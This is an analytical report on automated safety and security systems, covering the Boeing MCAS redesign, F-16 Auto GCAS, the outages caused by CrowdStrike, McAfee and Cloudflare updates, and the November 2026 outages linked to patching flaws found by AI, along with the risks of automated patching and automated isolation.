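| Sensors | One vane could trigger it | It compares both vanes and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | It could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | It activates once, and again only after the angle has fallen back to a low value |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | It stops while the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
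| Alert | "AOA DISAGREE" worked only with an optional gauge | The alert works on every aircraft |
| Training | Boeing did not advise any on MCAS | US airline pilots must complete special training |

Several of these changes would each have helped in both accidents. The vanes' readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air jet and up to 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have switched MCAS off. The new software also activates MCAS only if the measured angle rises from low to high after the flaps are up. A vane that has read too high since take-off, as on both flights, would not activate it.

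The limit on authority is the most general protection, because it works whatever caused the activation. The software compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS and the related speed trim function if the difference gets too large. Boeing based the limit on how much control the pilot would have left, whereas the old limit of 2.5 degrees per command did not account for how far the stabiliser had already moved.

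Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands, and rewrote the checklists. The FAA required that the redesigned aircraft fly safely after any foreseeable stabiliser failure without depending on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. The agency made MCAS safer by relying less on the pilots, although it also trained them better.

Boeing could let MCAS shut itself down because the aircraft can fly without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* calls MCAS "good to have but not necessary". But if the electronics detect that one vane has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other. The FAA accepted this because a second independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause at most one command of 2.5 degrees.

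Airlines resumed flying the MAX in December 2020, and over the next four years no crash was attributed to the new MCAS. The best-known accident of that period, the loss of a door panel from an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, did not involve MCAS. Compared with the earlier two crashes in five months, this record is good evidence that Boeing fixed the original fault, but weaker evidence about rarer faults, such as both vanes being wrong by a similar amount.

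### Taking over at the last moment

Three-quarters of F-16 deaths have come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Some had become disoriented, and others had passed out in a hard turn. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning or a request for approval. The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, worked on the problem for nearly three decades. They began flight tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and the Air Force fielded it in 2014.

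Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates what would happen if it started a recovery immediately, and takes over only when almost no time remains for one to succeed. It then rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it at any point.

Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, ranks last, the system should leave the pilot alone when its data are doubtful, even though it will then miss some crashes it could have prevented. The Air Force had flown without automatic recovery for decades, so a missed rescue left a pilot no worse off than before, but a wrongful takeover could kill someone who had been flying safely.

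The second priority explains the late activation. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, so a system that reacted to low altitude alone would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS instead responds to the time left to escape. A pilot who is awake and can see the ground will normally have pulled up before the system activates, so those who haven't are mostly unconscious, distracted or disoriented. Waiting therefore keeps nuisance activations low without a better sensor, but it leaves no time for a second attempt.

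Fighter Sweep describes a rescue in which a student passed out and the jet dived from about 17,000 feet. While an instructor was calling for the student to pull up, Auto GCAS began a recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The episode took less than 30 seconds. Pilots who pass out often stay unconscious for longer than the 15 or so seconds such a dive takes to reach the ground.

The highest published count, an undated AFRL figure, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, but the unconscious ones are unlikely to have done so. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, though this is the developer's estimate, not an observed rate. There is less evidence on nuisance activations. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed a number of F-16 pilots and had not met one who disliked the system, which would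 be surprising if it often took control needlessly.

### When automatic action is safe

Auto GCAS shows that an automated system can safely act without the pilot's approval if its trigger is measured reliably, its action is brief and its authority is limited. The original MCAS met none of these conditions. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, it could activate repeatedly without limit, and its commands could add up to more than the pilot could overcome.

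A system with limited authority can still act strongly. Auto GCAS flies the whole aircraft, which is far more control than MCAS ever had, but it does so for only a few seconds, the pilot can override it, and it only steers away from the ground. If it pulls up by mistake, the jet usually ends up higher, which gives the pilot more time to respond. When MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake soon after take-off, it used up the height the pilots needed to recover.

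What happens when the system does nothing also matters. A 737 can fly without MCAS, and an F-16 without Auto GCAS, so either system can shut off when its data look wrong. But a missile battery that shut down whenever its sensors disagreed could leave a city undefended.

### If an enemy controls the inputs

None of the crashes or rescues involved anyone trying to deceive the sensors. The FAA's case for the new MCAS depends on the assumption that vanes fail independently, which is reasonable for bird strikes and bad repairs. If each vane read falsely high on one flight in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would do so on only one flight in ten billion. But an attacker who could falsify one vane's data could probably falsify the other's too and keep the two within 5.5 degrees of each other, in which case comparing them would add almost no protection.

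The authority limit would be harder to defeat, since it depends on how far the stabiliser has moved and not on data from the vanes. An attacker could still trigger MCAS with false vane data, but the pilot could hold the nose up. To get past the limit, the attacker would have to interfere with the flight control computers or with their reading of the stabiliser's position.

Shutting down when sensors disagree creates a different weakness, because an attacker can switch off the protection by corrupting one sensor. This would achieve little against a 737, but it might be all an attacker wanted against an air defence or a program guarding a network. Auto GCAS has a similar problem in combat. An enemy who falsified the jet's position could make the system fail to respond to a real hill, or make it pull the jet up from low flight into view of enemy radar.

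Designers can limit how far a stabiliser moves, but they cannot limit a single missile launch in the same way, and in Patriot's automatic mode crews could do little except stop the shot. The nearest equivalent would be a cap on how many interceptors a battery may fire before a person must authorise more. That would limit the damage from a faulty classifier, but an attacker who knew the cap could use it up with cheap decoys before sending the real missile.

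## Security software that shut down what it guarded: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres. On 18 November 2025 a bad file brought down much of the network of Cloudflare, which delivers other organisations' web pages and filters out attacks on them. Cloudflare had a shorter failure on 5 December. Both companies caused these failures themselves, without any attack, by changing the data their defences run on in a way that broke the software reading it.

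### Why security software can do so much damage

Many security products on Windows run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that they can watch and stop other programs. Windows closes an ordinary program, such as a word processor, if it tries to read memory it isn't allowed to, but halts the whole machine if code in the kernel does the same. CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, also loads early in start-up so that malware cannot load first. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* describes Falcon as an application on each computer, backed by cloud services, that looks for unusual activity, reports it to administrators and automates some of the response.

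The same security software runs on a great many machines, so one mistake can reach all of them, whereas a Patriot battery misfires in only one place.

Security companies also update their products far more often than other software makers, because attackers keep changing their methods. In 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent new virus definitions almost every day. Cloudflare's system for detecting bots (programs that visit websites while posing as people) gets a new file every five minutes. Nobody can test a file thoroughly in five minutes, and companies have tended to treat such files as data that needs less checking than program code.

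### McAfee, 2010: a system file taken for a virus

An earlier failure looked much the same to users but had a different cause. On 21 April 2010 McAfee released a definition file meant to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that eWeek described as a real threat that attacks critical Windows files. The file also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate program that Windows uses to run background services, so McAfee's software quarantined that program on machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Computers shut down, crashed or lost their network connection, according to a Microsoft list that Newton (2010) passed on in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*.

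This was a misidentification, as when Patriot mistook a Tornado jet for a missile. The affected computers all had the same file, so one faulty definition caused the same error on all of them.

McAfee could not say how many computers it had disabled. eSchool News' *McAfee antivirus program freezes school computers* (2010), relaying the Associated Press, put the number in at least the thousands and possibly the hundreds of thousands. CBS News reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients unless they had traumas, such as gunshot wounds or injuries from car accidents. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

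The fullest explanation of how McAfee released the file comes from a customer. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) recounts a McAfee engineer's briefing to IT staff whose machines had failed. The engineer said a colleague had changed McAfee's test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back. As a result, testing missed the false positive on Windows XP.

McAfee then had trouble stopping the file because copies were on many of its servers and it could not switch them all off from one place. It had removed the file from its download servers for companies by early afternoon Eastern time, less than five hours after release, according to a statement in Krebs on Security (2010). DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* points out that the tool that companies used to update all their computers had probably spread the bad file faster, but could not undo the update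 on machines that had lost their network connection.

McAfee promised more testing and a whitelist of critical system files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update*. A whitelist is a good remedy for this kind of error because it can keep the software from quarantining a file Windows needs, even when a definition matches it. But malware often hides inside svchost.exe, so exempting that program from all scrutiny would give attackers a safe place. A whitelist also would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because Falcon did not classify any file as a threat.

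### CrowdStrike and the missing input

Falcon gets some of its rules from numbered "channel files" that CrowdStrike sends out. Channel File 291 held rules for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Each rule is a list of patterns that Falcon compares with a list of facts about an event, called inputs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for these rules called for 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

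CrowdStrike introduced the mismatch in February 2024, but it did no harm for five months because every rule sent out in that time had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific pattern in that position. The next time Windows notified Falcon of an event of this type, Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, the error halted Windows.

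Several checks could have prevented this.

| Stage | Why it missed the fault | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building Falcon | Nothing compared the number of inputs with the definition | The build tool has counted them since 27 July |
| Testing | The test rules all had a wildcard in the 21st position | Tests use a specific pattern in every position |
| Validating the file | The validator assumed Falcon would supply 21 inputs | A new check, due by 19 August, rejects patterns for inputs Falcon does not supply |
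| Running on a customer's computer | Falcon did not check that the list had a 21st value | Falcon checks the length of the list before reading it |
| Release | Every customer received the file at once | The file goes to small groups first |

The validator's approval was weak evidence that the file was safe, because the validator relied on the same wrong definition as the rule it was checking. Running the file once on an ordinary Windows machine with Falcon installed would have been a better test.

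Microsoft's certification programme did not catch the faulty file either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of Falcon to Microsoft's tests with the channel files current at the time, but it sends later channel files to customers without repeating the tests. CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data and contain no code, which explains why the file skipped the tests, but bad data can crash a computer as easily as bad code. The rules were patterns written by CrowdStrike's engineers, separate from the machine-learning models that Falcon also uses.

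CrowdStrike withdrew the file after about 80 minutes, but in that time the file had disabled an average of more than 100,000 machines a minute. Most of them could not download the corrected file, because Falcon loaded the bad one during start-up and crashed them again. Somebody had to go to each computer and delete the bad file by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* notes that some users got their machines working by rebooting them several times, presumably because a machine sometimes stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. By 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its usual number of Windows machines online.

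### Hospitals, flights and emergency calls

Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million is less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). The harm was far out of proportion to that share because Falcon's customers are mostly large organisations that many other people depend on.

The best evidence on hospitals comes from researchers who were already scanning American hospital networks from the outside to detect ransomware attacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. They identified 1,098 services that had stopped responding, of which 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading patient records and monitoring unborn babies.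 Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days.

These figures show which systems stopped responding over the internet and when, but not whether any patient was hurt. Some hospitals may have been able to keep using a system that appeared offline from outside, and others may have lost internal systems that no outside scan could detect. The study covered only hospitals using one brand of patient-record software. Of the 1,098 services, 631 were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify, so the total overstates the medical disruption.

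Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, disrupting travel for 1.3 million customers, according to a securities filing reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend about $170 million more on passengers and crews, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* that Delta's rivals fared much better. CrowdStrike caused the crash, but the length of the disruption evidently depended a good deal on each customer's ability to recover.

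The outage also disrupted 911 dispatch centres in several states, including Alaska and Arizona. The Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike’s Update* (2024) notes that telephone networks kept working, so people could still call even where the dispatchers' computers were down.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so when its software fails, people cannot reach the site even if the site's own computers are working. One part of that software, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model reads a file listing the traits, or features, it uses to calculate the score.

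Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made the query that built the feature file return duplicate rows. The software had room for 200 features and normally needed about 60, but the duplicates pushed the file past 200. The software had no instructions for handling an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors got error pages.

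At first, Cloudflare's whole network repeatedly failed and recovered, because the company was updating its database one part at a time and each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. Staff suspected a large attack rather than a fault of their own, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time. An automated test had detected a problem at 11:31, but staff did not stop the bad files until 14:24 or get most traffic flowing until 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

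The main outage lasted about three hours by that timeline. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, gives two hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference. Cloudflare has not published the exact share of traffic affected in November, but it wrote that this was its first outage in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic.

The bad file shut down the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, but some customers were still on an older version that did not crash. The older version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. This problem is harder to spot than a shutdown because the network looks healthy while it turns visitors away.

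Cloudflare's own security measures slowed the repair. Staff had trouble getting through access controls to the tools they needed. Customers trying to log in and change their settings had to pass Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that customers review any emergency changes they had made to get around Cloudflare, including who had approved them and whether they were still in place.

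### A hurried defence against a new flaw

In early December, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began gradually raising the amount of each incoming request it inspected, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool, which had no effect on customers' traffic, could not handle the larger size. Staff switched it off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

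Cloudflare staff exposed a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years when they used a "killswitch", a quick way to disable a misbehaving rule, on a type of rule they had never used it on before. The software skipped the rule, then tried to read its missing result and returned an error. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes, starting at 08:47 UTC on 5 December.

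The urgency of the React flaw cannot justify how Cloudflare released the change that caused the outage. That change could have waited, and the urgent part of the work was already going out in stages. Staff followed the standard procedure, which let them send a supposedly harmless change everywhere at once.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, the crash would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases are paired with rollback, which means keeping the last working version and returning to it when something goes wrong. Cloudflare already did both for new software, but not for configuration data. It released new software to its own employees first, then to customers on free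 plans, and rolled back a release automatically if it caused trouble.

Staging costs time, and during that time the machines at the back of the queue lack protection against the new threat. Let b be the chance that an update is faulty and C the cost of a crash to one machine. Let r be the chance that, during the wait, an attack that the update would have stopped hits that machine, and A the cost of that attack. If the first group reliably reveals a faulty update, waiting is worthwhile for the other machines when

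b·C > r·A

Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash the machine, and a crash does as much harm as a successful attack. Waiting an hour is worthwhile unless the attack would hit more than one machine in 10,000 during that hour. Few new threats spread that fast, though a computer worm might. This calculation probably understates the case for waiting, because a fault that strikes everywhere at once also disables the backup machines and overwhelms the people who do the repairs. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release was "rarely necessary".

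The first machines to receive an update must resemble the rest, or the test proves little. McAfee would have caught its error only if those machines had included some running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. The test must also measure the right things. A Cloudflare check that counted only error pages would have missed the fault in its older software, which wrongly gave every visitor a score of zero.

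Customers can stage updates themselves. In 2010, McAfee's engineer advised them to wait or to try each file on a few machines first. Jason asked what would happen if everybody waited. In that case, nobody would find the fault until they all installed the file together. A vendor can avoid this by deciding who gets an update first. CrowdStrike now does that and also lets customers choose when and where to install new rules, so a hospital can wait until others have tried them.

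### Whether the changes held

CrowdStrike published its analysis 18 days after the crash, too early to show how well its repairs worked. The added length check should prevent the exact failure of July 2024, and releasing updates in stages should limit the damage from unforeseen faults. But Falcon still runs in the kernel, so a bad update that gets past the early stages could crash a machine. CrowdStrike wrote that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could do without kernel access altogether.

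Cloudflare had not finished the changes it promised after its November outage when another struck in December. On 20 February 2026, a change made under the repair programme itself caused another outage. Staff had been removing customers' internet addresses by hand on request, and Cloudflare wanted a safer automatic process. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new process was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion. Because the request left one value blank, the database returned every address block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the process began deleting them all.

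The process worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, making the services that used them unreachable. The gradual pace limited the damage, but a person had to notice the problem because no automated check detected that far too much was being deleted. Recovery took hours because the process had also deleted some customers' settings, and the planned rollback system was not yet running. Cloudflare says the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but its own timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter.

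Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that clean-up is always dangerous because people are seldom certain that something is no longer in use. Cloudflare has proposed a circuit breaker that halts changes when they come too fast or affect too much. Like the limit Boeing added to MCAS, this restricts how much the automated system can do, and it should stop runaway deletions whatever their cause.

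In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme, somewhat later than its end-of-March target. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, each product either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced checking, or "fails closed", blocking it. Failing open is usually better for bot detection, because a few hours of extra bots do less harm than an unreachable website, but it also gives attackers a reason to try to break the detector. Failing closed is safer for a system that checks who may enter a company's network. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service turned away most users who tried to log in, but nobody whose login failed got through.

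Cloudflare also set up emergency access to 18 important services and had more than 200 staff practise using it. AI reviewers now check the company's code against rules drawn from past failures.

Cloudflare is confident that these changes would have prevented the November and December outages. By mid-August 2026 its list of post-mortems showed no newer failure, but the list omitted the February one, so this is weak evidence that the changes worked. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026), the company's customer dashboard partly failed in Europe on 20 November 2026, while cached pages and security filtering kept working. Unlike the fault a year earlier, this one did not spread to the defences, though customers had trouble changing their settings.

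## AI that finds flaws, fixes them and answers attacks

In mid-November 2026, bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, reportedly told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused a series of outages. The Washington Sun cited three people familiar with the private talks, and Stanciuc (2026) repeated the claim in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* without verifying it. On this account, banks and agencies had used AI models to examine their own systems, learned of many weaknesses at once, and overwhelmed the systems with the repairs, but no AI took the systems down itself.

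In public, however, the Trump administration said it saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

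Both accounts can be true. Clayton was ruling out a common attacker, but several organisations can still break their own systems in the same week because they are all rushing. Rushing explains some of that week's outages much better than others.

### Which outages came from patching

A patch is a software update that repairs a flaw. The table lists the causes that companies and officials have named for the main outages.

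| Date | What failed | Cause given | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | None shown |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding flights nationwide for more than four hours | A malfunction | None shown |
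| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug | A senator's office and the Sun's sources allege one |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None shown |
| 17 November | The NSA's internal network for classified messages | Patches for PHP, a programming language | Clayton confirmed it |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA outage. Clayton said in a television interview that some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched them, and several sources told CBS News the same (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and then staggered their return, because logging in put the most strain on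 the recovering network. Anonymous sources said intelligence work continued.

The word "rushed" doesn't quite fit even this case. PHP's developers released their emergency fixes on 21 October, 27 days before the network failed, and the NSA said the failure happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". The agency may have been working through a long list of systems. But an internal classified network is presumably harder for outsiders to reach than a public website, so the NSA could probably have tested longer there.

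The cause of the bank outages is less clear. Chase blamed a software bug but didn't say whether a patch had introduced it, according to Dina (2026) in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that botched patches caused both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". That account is second-hand, but it doesn't contradict Chase's, since a patch can contain a bug.

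Nobody has tied the aviation failure to a security patch. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, but it has not explained what its summer network fix was for, so the fix could have been for security. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, therefore claims too much. The article blames system updates and quotes a congressional official who thought organisations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

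If AI played any part in the NSA outage, it was in helping to find the flaws. The Next Web reported in October that security researchers had found the two critical PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. A month later, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance.

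### More flaws and less time to test the fixes

Software companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026). The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, and credits language models for finding so many.

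Each fix makes work for the organisations that install it. Krebs explains in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that corporate security teams often have to test updates one by one, in case one breaks other software on the network. Microsoft fixed about eight times as many flaws in October as it had a year earlier, and few security teams can have grown that much. Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help.

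Waiting to install a patch is dangerous because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. They compare the program before and after the update, work out from the changed lines what was wrong, and write code that breaks into machines whose owners haven't updated yet. This used to take skill and patience, but Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI for it. They counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the rise mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws, not to an increase in flaws that attackers had discovered first.

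The fixes for PHP, a language used by an estimated 70% of websites, showed how soon attacks can follow a release. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October, five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, though there was still no sign of mass exploitation. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to a December postmortem. Soon afterwards, on the day the NSA's network failed, American cyber authorities were urging everyone to patch a bug that a start-up had found with AI's help in Java, another very common language.

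The people who write the fixes are falling behind too. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though the ledger may lag behind the repairs. Many of those maintainers run free software projects with little money or staff, and an AI model can send them reports much faster than they can check them.

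### Most flaws are never attacked

Attackers exploit only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovers, according to a VulnCheck count reported in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by mid-October, while the US government had added only 26 flaws in Microsoft products that year to a list of those known to be under attack. These counts miss attacks that nobody noticed. They also don't show that the other 99% were harmless, because attackers would have exploited some of them if nobody had fixed them.

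Still, the low base rate matters when installing a fix carries its own risk. Suppose one fix in 1,000 breaks something at a given company, and that the failures are independent. With 170 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one breakage is about 16%. With 1,400, it is about 75%, even though each fix is as reliable as before. No company runs all the software that Microsoft repairs, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of fixes.

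If there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever attack a flaw, and the attackers would reach one in a hundred of the companies that left it open, a company that never installed the fix would have one chance in 10,000 of being hit. If the fix has one chance in 1,000 of causing an outage, installing it untested makes sense only if the attack would do more than ten times as much harm as the outage. For the PHP flaws, if attackers would hit one public website in ten within a week and the risk of an outage is the same, the owner should install the fix at once unless an outage would be a hundred times worse than a break-in.

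A company does best to rush a few fixes and test the rest properly. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra gave similar advice in October, when he told teams to start with the 26 flaws on the government's list. But a flaw gets onto the list only after attackers have used it against somebody.

Defenders therefore look for earlier signs, such as working attack code on public sites. AI has made this evidence less reliable. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written attack code is now common whenever a flaw gets a lot of attention. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, and they most often rejected a collection because it contained no attack code. A program that ranked flaws by counting such postings would put the most talked-about ones first, whether or not anyone could exploit them.

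### Machines that write the fix

If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, one answer is to let AI do the repairs. The best-known test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost of a task at about $152. It then offered the teams another $1.4 million to get their tools into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

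These results are more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since. They show that a machine can write a usable fix faster than many companies do, but not how often such a fix would cause trouble in use. The organisers checked that a patch removed the flaw and that the program still passed its tests, but a patch can break something the tests don't cover.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs and found that 7.8% had been counted as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests. Nearly 30% of the fixes that passed the benchmark made the program behave differently from the human-written repair. Many of those differences were harmless, but the researchers judged more than a quarter to be definite errors, or about one passing fix in twelve.

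People get fixes wrong as well. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues examined fixes that programmers made to large operating systems after release, and found that at least 15% to 24% of those sampled were incorrect. Of the incorrect fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or new security problems. The studies used different programs and standards, so comparing them can't show whether AI gets fixes wrong less often than programmers do. But programmers make enough mistakes that requiring people to write every patch would not make patches safe.

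In October 2025, Google introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws. Over the previous six months, Google had used it to contribute 72 fixes to open-source projects, and its researchers had reviewed each one before sending it. That review is a sensible precaution, but the fixes came to an average of 12 a month, and by summer 2026 more than 10,000 flaws were being disclosed worldwide each month.

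### Installing it

The November outages concerned the problem of installing patches safely, which is separate from writing them correctly. A patch can do exactly what its author intended and still stop a payroll system that relied on the old behaviour. The author, human or machine, usually knows nothing about that system. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the AI "may not know what else breaks when you fix it", and that the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

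That approver is formally a human in the loop, but in practice is like the Patriot officer who had a missile symbol on the screen and no other information. With hundreds of recommendations waiting and a warning that attackers may strike within days, most people will press "approve", and their automation bias will look like diligence. Forlini points out that nobody outside these organisations knows what information the approvers had before the November outages. The AI may have exaggerated the danger, or managers may have told their staff to approve everything quickly.

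Jeff Collins, another technology executive, says AI discovers flaws "at machine speed" while testing and installation remain "stuck at human speed". If he is right, removing the approver would save little time, because approving a patch takes a minute and finding out what it would break takes days. AI could help more by testing each patch on a copy of the customer's system and showing the approver what changed. Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 crash, would then limit the harm from any problems the test missed.

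People disagree about how long the squeeze will last. Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying faults, and compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Old programs contain a finite number of bugs, but programmers are also using AI to write new software very quickly. Peter Girnus of the security company Trend Micro told CRN, in *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, that the volume is "quite overwhelming". If the new code is as faulty as the old, the number of flaws may not peak for years.

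### Cutting off a computer or an account

Besides patching holes before an attack, automated defences can respond while one is under way. Programs on each computer, and in the service that checks logins, send records of activity to a central system. When the records look enough like an intrusion, that system can isolate the affected computer by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security staff. It can also disable a user's account or block traffic from an internet address. Microsoft's Defender products already take some of these actions without waiting for a person, and staff can reverse them afterwards.

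The argument for responding automatically is that intruders move fast. They seldom land on the machine they want, so they break into one computer and use it to reach others. CrowdStrike calls the time between the first computer and the next "breakout time". According to CrowdStrike figures reported by CRN, the average for criminals fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Isolating the first computer within that time confines the attack to one machine, whereas an hour later the intruder may have taken over the server that controls everyone's passwords.

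CRN's experts mostly work for companies that sell security tools, so they benefit when customers want more automation. But they speak openly about why customers hesitate. Paul Nguyen of the start-up Permiso said security staff who cut off the chief executive's email worry about losing their jobs.

### A hundred wrong isolations a day

Suppose a company with 10,000 computers has a security system that examines 10 million events a day, such as logins, new programs and network connections. Ten of these events are part of real attacks. The system catches all ten and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 100,000. It still raises about 100 false alarms a day, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

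If the system isolates a computer at every alarm, it cuts off about 100 people a day who have done nothing wrong. Each computer would be wrongly isolated about once every hundred days. For only half of all alarms to be false, the system would have to flag just one in a million harmless events.

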